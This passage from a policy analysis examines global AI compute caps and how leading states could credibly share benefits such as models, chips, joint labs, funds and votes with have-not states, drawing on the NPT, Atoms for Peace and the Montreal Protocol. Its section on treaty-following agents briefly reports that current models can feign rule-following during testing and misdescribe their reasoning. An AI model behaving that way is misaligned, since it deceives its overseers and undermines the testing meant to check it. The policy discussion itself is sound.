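Handing over the weights would remove most of the dependence. But nobody can recall a downloaded model, and whoever has the weights can train the safeguards away. Sharing them would therefore defeat the purpose of a cap meant to stop terrorists from using today's models to make biological weapons. If the cap is meant to guard against a future superintelligence, governments could share older models that have proved safe with much less risk.

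### Computing power and Belfield's chip agreement

Computing power is more flexible than a finished model, since the recipient can use it to train, adapt or run the models it chooses. Dennis and colleagues suggest that states could pool chips and allocate time on them, or subsidize cloud computing for developers in poorer countries. A cloud provider can increase or withdraw this support as needs change, and it can check for large training runs. If a country owns its chips, it is harder to cut off, but its use of them is harder to monitor.

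How the leaders could safely share computing power depends heavily on the level of the cap. A gift of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million at the prices MIRI used for its draft treaty. At the efficiency MIRI assumes, those chips would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days but would need more than 300 years to reach Waslekar's cap of 10²⁸ FLOP. The leaders could therefore safely give away many chips under a high cap, but under a low one they could safely share computing power only as monitored cloud time or in inspected data centers.

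In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposes making the right to buy chips a reward for regulating AI. An International AI Agency would write standards for large training runs and check that states follow them. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research, access and benefit sharing. Members of a Secure Chips Agreement would refuse to export large quantities of the best AI chips to any state that the agency had not found compliant.

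To qualify, a state would need domestic rules that met the agency's standards, and it would have to track its chips. Belfield would introduce the system gradually:

1. Chip companies give each advanced chip an identity number and report transfers to a registry. Reports from six companies would be enough to start.
2. Each holder becomes responsible for the chips in its custody, and auditors make random checks.
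3. New chips include security features, such as a way to verify their location.
4. Members stop supplying states that stay outside the agency's system.

Stockpiling chips would not protect a state for long, because chips soon go out of date. The agreement would not restrict ordinary electronics. In an earlier paper, Belfield and his co-authors estimate that the chips it would restrict are fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced.

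Belfield's agreement has one clear advantage over the NPT, which has a fixed cut-off date. A state's position under the agreement depends on its conduct, so a state that fails the first assessment can change its rules and try again. Belfield accepts that critics might still see an unfair division like the NPT's. He also expects that large chip importers without strong AI rules, such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, could resent the restrictions.

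Calling this benefit sharing is a stretch, since the benefit is permission to buy something at full price. Dennis and colleagues warn of a similar tactic, where leading states restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to relax the restrictions in a deal that mostly protects their lead. Belfield answers that export controls already exist and that his agreement would at least offer a way out of them. That argument is stronger for China than for India, which no longer faces the Biden-era quotas and would be accepting new conditions on purchases it can already make.

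### Joint laboratories and trained staff

A joint laboratory would pool money, chips and researchers in one institution and share the results among its members. A treaty could make it the only place allowed to exceed the cap. This form of benefit-sharing would do the most for a state's standing, because its scientists would help build the best models and its government could have a vote on how to use them.

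Waslekar's plan combines a cap with a shared laboratory and regional centers. In Founding Fuel, he proposes that India lead developing countries in calling for an "AI of Humanity Agreement". The cap would be about 100,000 times the compute that Indian language models were then using, and members would review it every five years. The laboratory would help developing countries approach the cap sooner than they could alone. Regional centers could matter more to the many members that would never host the laboratory and would otherwise lose their best researchers to it.

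But Waslekar no longer seems to be pressing this part of the plan on the Indian government. When Waslekar and colleagues published advice for policymakers in January 2026, they did not include the cap, the laboratory or the regional centers in their summary of recommendations. They called for 10 to 12 centers within India for using AI in science, more domestic chips, and using the size of India's market to bargain with foreign suppliers.

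Belfield describes a different joint project, led by the United States and open to allied democracies and major companies. His closest model is the program that developed the F-35 fighter. That program divided its partners into three tiers by how much they paid, and a partner's tier affected how much technology it received, which contracts it could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft. An AI laboratory on that model would give Britain or Japan more standing than they have now, but it would reproduce today's ranking of states among its members and exclude most developing countries.

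CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, is more equal, with one vote for each member state. But Belfield points out that CERN's research has little military use, so its members risk little by being open. The uranium enrichment company that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands set up in the early 1970s is a better warning. A. Q. Khan, who worked for one of its Dutch subcontractors, took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan and used them in its bomb program. Researchers at a joint AI laboratory could memorize training methods and take them home without copying any files.

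Training foreign staff raises the same concern on a smaller scale. It is also popular, with over 140 countries co-sponsoring a UN resolution on building AI skills and capacity, according to IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit*. But training alone may not do much for the countries that receive it. Dennis and colleagues cite a 2022 estimate that only a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India had stayed there. Without good jobs and enough chips at home, trainees could end up working for the leading states' companies.

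### Money, security and votes

Cash has the advantage that a government can spend it on whatever its people need most, including things unrelated to AI. Dennis and colleagues discuss a "windfall clause", under which an AI company would promise in advance to donate part of its profits above a very high threshold. Another option is an international fund that owns shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. Its payments would tend to rise if AI companies took over more of the world economy, which is when other countries would most need the money.

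Promises to share benefits have a poor record. In 2023, only five of 31 wealthy donor countries exceeded the UN target of spending 0.7% of national income on foreign aid. OpenAI once limited investors' returns, with anything above the limit going to a nonprofit, but later abandoned the limit. A strict halt could also leave less profit to share. Money would not help a government whose main complaint is that other countries control its AI.

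Insecurity is harder to compensate for. Leading states could share tools that find and repair software flaws or detect disease outbreaks early. Dennis and colleagues compare this to how the United States shares data on orbiting objects with other governments, including China's, to prevent satellite collisions. But a tool that finds software flaws also helps attackers, and no software could reassure a country about a hostile neighbor the way an alliance can.

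Low standing may be the easiest complaint to address, because states can be given votes without being given chips. Dennis and colleagues cite a UN count of seven major AI governance initiatives outside the UN. Only the G7 countries belonged to all seven, while 118 countries belonged to none. They suggest "sharing governance" as a further benefit. For example, MIRI's draft treaty could give other states votes on the thresholds that only Washington and Beijing control in the current draft.

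| What is shared | Complaint it best answers | Does it spread what the cap contains? |
|---|---|---|
| Use of models on the supplier's computers | Lost income | Hardly, since the supplier keeps the weights |
| Model weights | Dependence | Yes, permanently |
| Cloud computing time | Lost income | Only if nobody checks for large training runs |
| Chips | Dependence | Yes, unless inspectors can monitor them |
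| Joint laboratory | Low standing | To its members, and through staff who leave |
| Training of staff | Dependence, slowly | Some know-how |
| Money | Lost income | Only if the recipient buys chips |
| Defensive tools | Insecurity | Partly, since attackers can use some of them |
| Votes on the rules | Low standing | No |

Sharing could also change whether a state wants to race. Dennis and colleagues explain that a credible promise of benefits makes losing the race less harmful to a state, which then has less reason to take risks to win. But if the leaders share technology that brings a follower closer to the frontier, the follower may decide it has a chance of winning. Sharing money or access to models carries less of this risk than sharing chips or training methods.

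### Assured access in return for safety commitments

Stanford's Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance describes a possible bargain in which the United States would guarantee other countries access to frontier AI in return for commitments on safety and security. Countries might accept even if open models met most of their needs, because they would want the best systems for a few demanding purposes. The experts at its workshop with the Carnegie Endowment saw three obstacles to such a deal.

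Many governments do not regard the United States as a reliable long-term partner. Without trust, American assurances matter less than each side's ability to hurt the other. Workshop participants also questioned whether the US government could run a complicated program of partnerships. Philanthropic organizations have begun to arrange deals between American AI companies and developing countries for particular uses, but these may have little overall effect.

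Another obstacle is that many countries have little to trade. The bargain looks most workable with a country like India, which has valuable data, or Brazil, which has energy. Even these countries may be able to use their leverage only once, since a supplier they threaten will look for alternatives. A compute cap would let other states offer something new, their agreement not to build large models. That promise is worth a lot from South Korea but very little from a country that could not build one anyway. If Washington negotiated with each government separately, the poorest would probably get the worst terms, so they would do better under a treaty that gave every member the same basic access.

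The last obstacle is that governments disagree about the risks. A government that considers AI catastrophes remote will see a safety commitment as a burden with no benefit. Some of the Indian experts Waslekar and colleagues interviewed take this view. Sundaraparipurnan Narayanan, an AI ethics researcher, told them that existential risk would "never be central to India's discourse" and named biased data, misuse of surveillance and fragile supply chains as the real dangers. Srinivasa Chakravarthy, a neuroscientist at IIT Madras, compared AI to nuclear energy, which once seemed to threaten humanity's existence: "The threat is still there. But we are still there, too!"

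However, official opinion may be shifting. India's November 2025 AI guidelines listed loss of control and national security threats among the risks to manage. An agreement might also find more support if its safety commitments covered fraud and cyberattacks, which already worry Indian officials.

### Atoms for Peace

The United States made a similar offer in December 1953, when President Eisenhower proposed in his "Atoms for Peace" speech that countries share peaceful nuclear technology through an international agency. The IAEA opened four years later. The United States and other suppliers trained foreign scientists and helped dozens of countries build reactors. Article IV of the NPT later recognized a right to peaceful nuclear energy and required members to help others if they could. The bargain offered states without the bomb this material benefit and the promise of disarmament in Article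 VI.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, tested whether civilian nuclear assistance helped spread nuclear weapons. He collected more than 2,000 bilateral agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation signed from 1950 to 2000. Using statistical models that allowed for other influences, he found that countries that received more assistance were more likely to start a weapons program and to succeed at it. The effect was stronger for countries under military threat, and it appeared even for assistance that seemed harmless, such as training scientists or supplying research reactors. Fuhrmann concluded that "proliferation-proof" nuclear assistance does not exist.

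He argues that civilian help makes a later weapons program cheaper and more likely to work, which tempts leaders to start one when a threat appears. India's use of a Canadian reactor for its 1974 test fits this account well. But the causation could also run the other way. A government that already wanted a bomb had good reason to sign civilian agreements first, and researchers cannot fully capture that intent in a statistical model.

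Four scholars responded in *Correspondence* (Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues, 2010). One of them, Matthew Kroenig, had studied a narrower category, sensitive nuclear assistance, and found that it also made countries more likely to acquire weapons. If only the most sensitive help is dangerous, suppliers can withhold it and share the rest.

The main challenge came later, from *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller, 2017), which found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely to seek nuclear weapons than countries without them. Among countries that did seek weapons, those with power programs were not significantly more likely to get them. *Nuclear energy programs do not increase likelihood of proliferation, study finds* (2017), a summary of the study, reports that of more than 15 countries that pursued the bomb after the first power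 reactor opened, only Argentina, Brazil, India, Iran and Pakistan began seeking it after starting an energy program.

Miller agrees that nuclear power makes a country more capable of building a bomb, but argues that two political effects offset this. A power program brings in inspectors and foreign suppliers and gives intelligence agencies something to watch, so a secret weapons program is easier to detect. It also gives the country more to lose from sanctions, because its power stations may depend on imported fuel and equipment.

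"Not significantly more likely" can still mean twice as likely, because a difference that large can fail a test of statistical significance when there are so few weapons programs to count. A hostile article, CleanTechnica's *Self-Styled “Pro-Nuclear Environmentalists” In Denial About Connections Between Nuclear Power & Weapons*, quotes a figure under which the yearly chance of starting a weapons program was more than twice as high in countries with power reactors in operation or under construction. Miller and Fuhrmann also measured different things. Fuhrmann counted all kinds of civilian help, much of which never led to a power station, so a country could receive training and a research reactor without becoming dependent on imported fuel. They could both be right if know-how raises the risk of a weapons program and continuing dependence on imported fuel lowers it.

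For AI, this suggests that a one-time gift of chips, weights or training is riskier for the cap than a service the supplier has to keep providing. A country whose banks and hospitals ran on shared models would have a strong reason not to cheat. But this dependence is also one of have-not states' complaints. Offering them more independence would make them more willing to join the agreement, though it would also make leaving easier.

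Some nuclear agreements are meant to separate safe help from sensitive help. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* describes the "Gold Standard", under which the United Arab Emirates in 2009, and later Taiwan, gave up making nuclear fuel in return for American civilian cooperation. The AI equivalent would offer models and cloud time to states that gave up large training runs. But few countries have been willing to accept the nuclear terms. Jordan refused them, and Vietnam got an agreement in 2014 without a binding ban on fuel-making.

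Suppliers may also choose recipients for the wrong reasons. Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, found that states gave civilian nuclear help mostly to strengthen their alliances, support the enemies of their enemies and befriend other democracies. He found very little evidence that concern about proliferation guided them. An AI program run by the United States alone might similarly favor useful partners over countries that kept to the cap.

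### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for paying countries to accept limits is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which restricted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). These chemicals, used in refrigerators and spray cans, destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The protocol required rich countries to halve their CFC use by 1998 and gave developing countries a ten-year grace period if they used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year.

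India and China did not join the treaty. They had more than a third of the world's people but used few CFCs, and both expected to need many more refrigerators. Joining would have meant giving up a cheap chemical that rich countries had used for decades, and the treaty included no definite sum for the more expensive substitutes. Their absence was a serious problem because growth in their CFC use could have cancelled out much of the reduction elsewhere.

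At a conference in London in June 1990, the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase out CFCs completely, by 2000 in rich countries and by 2010 in developing ones. They also created the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of compliance, such as converting a refrigerator factory. The United States opposed the fund until shortly before the conference. Rich countries promised $160 million for the first three years, rising to $240 million if India and China joined. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

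Besides money, China and India had a trade reason to join. They wanted to export, and the treaty restricted trade in CFCs, and in some products containing them, with countries outside it. But these restrictions had been in the treaty since 1987, and the two countries joined only after the London conference, so the new terms probably tipped the decision.

The fund also gave developing countries influence. They hold seven of the 14 seats on its executive committee, and if the committee cannot reach consensus, a decision needs majorities among both the rich and the developing members. The parties have kept replenishing the fund, most recently with $965 million for 2024 to 2026. It was not always as successful in securing technology, however. When the Indian company SRF tried to buy the process for making a leading CFC substitute, the foreign owner asked for $25 million, and SRF developed its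 own process instead.

The Montreal Protocol's grace period is an interesting model for AI because it reverses grandfathering. The protocol made the countries that had caused most of the damage cut their use of ozone-depleting chemicals first and let the others increase theirs for a while. A compute cap could likewise stop the leaders now and allow everyone else to train models up to the size of Grok 4 for ten years. The others would have a chance to catch up without the world's most powerful models getting any larger. MIRI would presumably object that this requires large chip clusters in many more countries, any of which could use them to break the agreement.

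Negotiators could also borrow the per-person test. India's public program has about 26 chips per million people, and Denmark's Gefion supercomputer alone has about 255 H100s per million people. The United States has roughly 36,000 H100-equivalents per million people if its share of the world's stock matches its share of the capacity added since 2022. A limit of 1,000 per million would therefore exempt many rich countries as well as poor ones.

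Paying for an AI agreement would be much harder than paying for the Montreal Protocol. A refrigerator with a CFC substitute still keeps food cold, so the Multilateral Fund had to cover only the cost of switching. Nobody knows of an equally good substitute for more capable AI, and a state that accepted a cap could ask for compensation for all the growth it might miss. If a cap cost India 0.1% of its roughly $4 trillion GDP, the loss would be $4 billion a year, 12 times what the fund now raises annually for all developing countries combined. The fund's whole $965 million would buy about 31,000 H100s, fewer than the Indian government's program already has.

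The Montreal Protocol is a more encouraging precedent for cases where states disagree about risk. Ozone loss was slight over the tropics, and skin cancer was a greater danger to pale-skinned populations, so India had less to fear than Australia or Sweden. India still joined once the terms improved. Governments may not need to share the leading states' fear of AI catastrophe to join a compute cap, if they are offered enough.

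### Which terms would suit which states

Low-income countries have the most to gain from cheap access to models, along with money for electricity, internet connections and other needs more pressing than AI. Chips would do little for a country without the engineers and power to use them. These countries also have the least bargaining power. That is a reason to offer them all the same terms and to let them elect some of the people who run the fund, as developing countries do under the Montreal Protocol.

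India and Brazil are in a similar position to India and China in 1990, because what they might build later matters more than what they have now. They are likely to want room to catch up as well as compensation. A high cap or a grace period would suit them, along with inspected chips, a regional laboratory and a vote on the thresholds. If the leading states insisted on a cap as low as MIRI's, they could not offer room to grow or many chips, so they would have to offer far more money and access.

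The Gulf states already have money and energy and mainly want chips. Belfield's agreement would suit them better than it would most countries, if they accepted inspections and the standards did not change with every American administration.

Cash would matter very little to Britain, France, Japan or South Korea. A joint laboratory with equal votes would address their concern about standing, and they have the researchers and money to contribute. They could also reasonably ask to hold copies of the laboratory's models, which would reduce their dependence, although each copy would increase the risk of theft.

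A state that fears attack by a neighbor is the hardest to satisfy. Taiwan, for instance, would benefit from better cyber defenses, but it would care far more about whether the cap also bound China and whether the United States would come to its defense. If Taiwan concluded that only a frontier model of its own could keep it safe, no amount of money or cloud time would be a good substitute.

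## Making the promises to have-nots credible

A state that accepts a compute cap cancels training runs on the first day, and its engineers start looking for other work. In return it gets cloud time, money or restraint by the leading states, but these arrive over many years, and the leading states can stop delivering them. The longer the state has been out of the race, the less it can do if that happens. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. The two sides may never make a deal that would benefit both, because one of them can't be trusted to keep it later.

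### Why payments unravel

Stafford and Trager modeled the problem mathematically in a preliminary paper, *The IAEA Solution* (2022). Two states compete to reach a breakthrough in AI. In each period, they decide whether to do research, which costs money, succeeds only some of the time, and occasionally causes accidents that hurt both states. The leader can share some of its discoveries with the laggard or pay it to stay out.

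Paying the laggard to stop racing often fails because the leader has less to fear as it pulls ahead, and eventually has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can foresee this, so it would rather resume racing while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so they never reach a deal. One large payment at the start fails because the laggard can take the money and keep racing. Sharing technology can work because each transfer stops the laggard from falling further behind, which preserves its threat to race again.

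Whether the deal holds depends partly on how far behind the laggard is. In one of the paper's calculations, both states keep the deal when the laggard is two discoveries behind. If it is only one behind, it prefers to race, and if it is three or more behind, the leader prefers to stop sharing. Most have-not states are so far behind in AI that their threat to race is weak from the start.

However, if accidents caused by the laggard's research would do enough damage, the leader will keep sharing no matter how large the gap becomes. A government therefore has a lasting reason to pay others not to build superintelligence if it thinks anyone's could kill everyone, but not if it signs mainly to protect its lead. Outsiders may struggle to tell which motive a government has, and they also have reasons for suspicion. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of AI Benefit Sharing* describes a historical pattern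 in which the Global Majority, roughly the countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America, has fared badly under international benefit-sharing.

### What one draft treaty promises

*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) contains the full text of a possible treaty that Miotti drafted with Akash Wasil. The treaty would ban AI systems above 10²⁴ FLOP, the same limit as in MIRI's later draft. But it would ban "possession and use" as well as development, so the leading states could not keep their largest existing models. In that respect it is much harder on them than the NPT.

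Elsewhere the draft borrows heavily from the NPT.

| Subject | NPT | Miotti's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to negotiate | "negotiations in good faith on effective measures" | "in good faith negotiations on effective measures" |
| Aim of the talks | "cessation of the nuclear arms race" and "nuclear disarmament" | "cessation of an artificial intelligence arms race" and prevention of future ones |
| Deadline | "at an early date", for the arms race only | None |
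| Sharing benefits | "the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials" and information | "effective measures" so that benefits "are distributed globally" |
| Grounds for leaving | "extraordinary events" that threaten "supreme interests" | The same |
| Notice before leaving | Three months | Six months |

The clause on the arms race repeats Article VI of the NPT almost word for word, but omits "at an early date". After half a century of argument over whether good-faith negotiations have to produce a result, a have-not government would be unwise to rely on that wording again. The weakness matters less here than it did in the NPT, however, because the ban itself already binds the leaders.

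The promise on benefits is the bigger problem. It sets no sum or date, so nobody could show that a government had broken it, and it carries no penalty. It also applies to "each State Party", so Kenya would owe the same vague collaboration as the United States.

The draft would enter into force 60 days after the second ratification. Two small countries could therefore bind themselves to the cap while American and Chinese companies continued training. A have-not government could avoid this by insisting that its duties begin only once the leading states have ratified.

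### What would make the promises harder to break

The leaders could deliver some benefits before any limits take effect, but a recipient might then take the benefits and refuse the limits. An escrow account, in which a neutral party holds the money until both sides have done what they promised, would reduce that risk. In January 1981 the United States moved about $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets into escrow at the Bank of England, to be released once Algeria confirmed that the American hostages had left Iran. For AI, a neutral bank could hold several years of payments and release each one when inspectors confirmed that the recipient had kept to the cap. The leaders would lose the use of the money and most of their freedom to change their minds. Escrow suits cash better than chips, because chips become outdated in storage.

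Limits could also bind the leaders first, as the Montreal Protocol's did. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would probably last a couple of years before anyone else did. If so, the United States and China could stop a year before the others and still be ahead, though they would lose a year of progress and part of their lead.

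Joint control of hardware would protect have-nots against a donor that changes its mind. Ansari warns that remote switches and location locks on chips would concentrate power in a few chip-producing states, above all the United States, and that importing countries will resist them. If Washington can turn off the chips it gives away, recipients still depend on its promise not to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes putting each chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra processor that enforces rules about how the chip is used. A quorum of states could have the power to set those rules. If the quorum had to include some recipients, the donor could not disable the chips alone.

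The same hardware could restrict the leaders' chips if they stopped paying. MIRI's draft raises the possibility of mutual kill switches that would let the United States and China each permanently shut down the other's large clusters. A share in such a switch would give have-nots the leverage they otherwise lack. But the leaders would be trusting other governments with the power to shut down data centers that their own banks and hospitals depend on.

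A data center in a neutral country sounds less alarming. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers using one to check AI workloads. Building one that rivals trust might take years of collaboration, because any of the many companies in the chip supply chain could have planted a weakness in the hardware.

Votes for have-nots would help most in deciding who has broken the deal. Dennis and colleagues note that leading states may want to give benefits only to recipients that adopt common rules. If a leader alone decides whether recipients have complied, it can always find a reason to withhold the benefits. A panel with have-not members could judge both sides, though leaders would lose that excuse.

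Review dates are easy to promise and often of little value to have-nots. Miotti's draft treaty has a review conference every year and MIRI's has one every three years, but both treaties would continue whatever the conference concluded. A review gives have-nots leverage only if something expires unless they agree to renew it, as the NPT would have expired without the 1995 extension. The leading states would then have to win the have-nots' votes again at each renewal.

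*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that a safety pact doesn't need trust if cheating is easy enough to detect and the consequences are serious enough to deter it. Broken promises of benefits are easy to detect, because a government knows whether its chips have arrived. It is harder to impose serious consequences for a missed delivery.

### A ten-year cap with yearly transfers

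A treaty could lapse automatically if the leaders missed a transfer. Stafford and Trager study a similar rule, under which the leader shares technology on a schedule and the deal ends if the leader misses a date. They find that this deal can hold under some conditions, even when the laggard can't see what the leader has discovered.

A hypothetical example shows when this arrangement would fail. Suppose the leaders agree to give a group of have-nots compute worth 10 units at the start of each year for ten years, and the cap ends for everyone if a transfer doesn't arrive. The have-nots' own AI program would be worth 8 units a year to them if they had never stopped it, but each idle year lowers that yearly value by 1 because chips wear out and engineers leave. Once restarted, the program stays at its remaining yearly value. For every unit the program is worth to the have-nots, the leaders lose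 2.5 units through competition and danger.

The leaders would be foolish to break the deal in year one. They would save ten transfers, or 100 units, but the have-nots would restart at full strength and cost them

2.5 × 8 × 10 = 200 units.

By year eight the have-nots' program has been idle for seven years and is worth only 1 unit a year. The leaders would save three transfers, or 30 units, and lose

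2.5 × 1 × 3 = 7.5 units.

They would come out 22.5 ahead, and no other year would be a better time for them to stop.

The have-nots can work this out before signing. They would receive seven transfers and then have three years of a weak program, worth 73 units in total, while staying out of the treaty would give them 80. So they refuse, even though ten full transfers would have been worth 100 to them and the leaders would have lost half as much as in a race.

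Now suppose the have-nots keep their strength, perhaps because the transfers are chips they own and their engineers stay in practice on permitted training runs. Their program is still worth 8 units a year in year eight, and the leaders keep making the transfers because missing one would save them 30 units and lose them 60. But the have-nots could now take the year-eight transfer and restart immediately, which would give them 10 + (8 × 3) = 34 units instead of 30.

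The table shows what each side would gain or lose by breaking the deal, compared with both sides keeping it to the end.

| Who breaks the deal | Have-nots' program | Year one | Year eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders | Fades | −100 | +22.5 |
| Leaders | Keeps its strength | −100 | −30 |
| Have-nots | Fades | −10 | −17 |
| Have-nots | Keeps its strength | −10 | +4 |

Monthly transfers would remove the have-nots' temptation to take a transfer and break their promises, since each transfer would be worth less than one unit. The leaders' temptation is harder to remove because it comes from the have-nots' weakness.

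Automatic lapse also has a flaw that the example leaves out. A leader that wanted to resume racing could escape the whole treaty by missing one transfer. It would be better if a missed transfer released only the states that were owed it and the leaders stayed bound.

### How the limits would end

Have-nots also need to know when the cap will end and who decides. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed how earlier treaties handle this, including the NPT, the Washington Naval Treaty, the Montreal Protocol, the Paris Agreement and the main American–Soviet arms treaties. None set specific criteria for ending the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. They deal mainly with states that want to leave before then.

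Finke looks for a relaxation condition, an agreed test that would raise the limit once met, and judges candidates by four criteria. The most important is accuracy, meaning that the condition should be met only when the danger has fallen, even if companies try to game it. The second is that the condition should leave states enough sovereignty that they don't feel trapped. The third is that states should be able to verify it, and the fourth is that it should have worked in earlier treaties.

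| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
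| Conditions set later | Not rated | Not rated | High | Medium |

"Preparedness" covers both safety research and society's ability to cope with AI. It is the only option that scores high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to measure it well.

So Finke recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would run for five years, during which a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions by then, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to researching the ozone layer and left binding cuts to the later Montreal Protocol. Finke's version would impose the limits first and postpone only the conditions for relaxing them.

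A fixed term would help have-nots that had signed, because the leaders would need their agreement to continue the caps. But Finke suggests that if unanimity seemed too unlikely, a chosen subset of signatories could decide instead. If that subset were the United States and China, the other signatories would lose their leverage.

A party could also leave on four months' notice after extraordinary events. Finke bases this figure on a scenario in which the NATO countries and China have signed and an outsider, previously far behind, buys enough chips to train a model at the limit. The fastest frontier data center so far took around four months to build, so a signatory could leave in time to stay ahead. Finke, who thinks every capable state would probably sign, would drop the withdrawal clause if no such outsider existed. Still, if a country like India stayed out, it could fairly complain that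 the notice period was designed to stop it from catching up.

### Conditions that only the leaders can meet

Most countries could not pass some of Finke's possible tests of preparedness. One would require a model that exceeds a set level of capability and that testers cannot provoke into harmful answers. Another would require a similarly capable model whose outputs researchers can explain. Only a state with advanced models, and the chips to study them, could meet either condition.

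If the compute cap rises for everyone once one developer passes the safety test, an Indian laboratory gains the same legal right as an American one. If only the developer that passed is licensed to exceed the cap, the law keeps today's ranking of states in place on safety grounds.

Even an equal increase in the limit would favor the leaders at first. If the limit rose to 10²⁷ FLOP, Amazon's Indiana data center could reach it within weeks, while India's public chips would need most of a year. A treaty could compensate by raising the have-nots' limit first.

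The agreement could also make delivery of the promised benefits a condition for lifting the restrictions. Leading states would then have to deliver before they could resume training. They would probably be most eager to resume late in the halt, when they would otherwise have the least reason to deliver. MIRI already suggests that governments may want to deal with problems such as concentrated power and unemployment before they lift the restrictions, so a condition about benefits would fit its approach. The drawback for the leading states is that a dispute over benefits could delay useful AI after the danger had passed.

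### AI agents that refuse to break a treaty

A government might instead give up some of its ability to cheat. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states use AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) that obey their government unless an order would violate a particular treaty. Before acting, an agent would find the relevant provisions, consider plausible readings of them and estimate the risk of a breach. It would refuse if the risk was too high. The article suggests this could make promises to share the benefits of AI "nearly irrevocable", even if the gap between the states became very large.

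If such agents managed a leading state's cloud computers, they would refuse an official's order to cancel Kenya's share. But refusing forbidden orders does not get new chips bought and shipped. For that, the treaty would have to require the agents to make the transfers, and the government would have to give them control of the money.

The government could also get rid of the agents, since, as *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out, a user could shut down an agent whose commitment had become inconvenient. *Treaty-Following AI* observes that recipients would presumably notice missed transfers, but they would notice them without agents too. Bound agents would help more with promises that are hard to monitor, such as a ban on using AI to speed up AI research. Other states would then need to verify which agents a government was running and with what instructions, and that problem remains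 unsolved. Current models can also pretend to follow rules during testing and misdescribe their own legal reasoning.

If the technology did work, it could make promises too binding. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) warns that binding commitments can enable extortion and leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. For example, an agent might keep supplying computing power to a government that was using it to design biological weapons. Any irrevocable promise would need an exception for such cases, which the leaders could try to abuse.

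### Does an easy exit weaken the halt?

A clause that releases have-nots when the leaders default also makes the halt easier to end. MIRI's draft has no expiry date, and MIRI argues in its commentary for barriers to withdrawal because a country that left to build superintelligence might prompt others to follow. MIRI also thinks a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but still be too short. Finke acknowledges that a known end date has another drawback, because developers could spend the agreement's last years preparing to train as fast as possible once it expired.

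Finke answers that a state with no acceptable way out is more likely to break the agreement. Governments may change their views of AI quickly, and will want a plausible exit if they do. An open withdrawal at least gives the other states some warning, unlike a secret training run. This is a good argument for having an exit, but it doesn't justify a notice period as short as four months. MIRI's 12 months would give inspectors much more time to deal with the departing state's chips.

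The treaty could penalize broken promises without loosening the limits. Leading states that missed a payment could forfeit money held in escrow, or lose their votes until they paid. The treaty could also reduce the number of chips they may run, so that a default would make the halt stricter. This last penalty should answer most of the safety objection, and it would work even for have-nots too weak to threaten a race. Washington and Beijing would probably resist it more than any other term, because someone else would need the power to switch off their chips.
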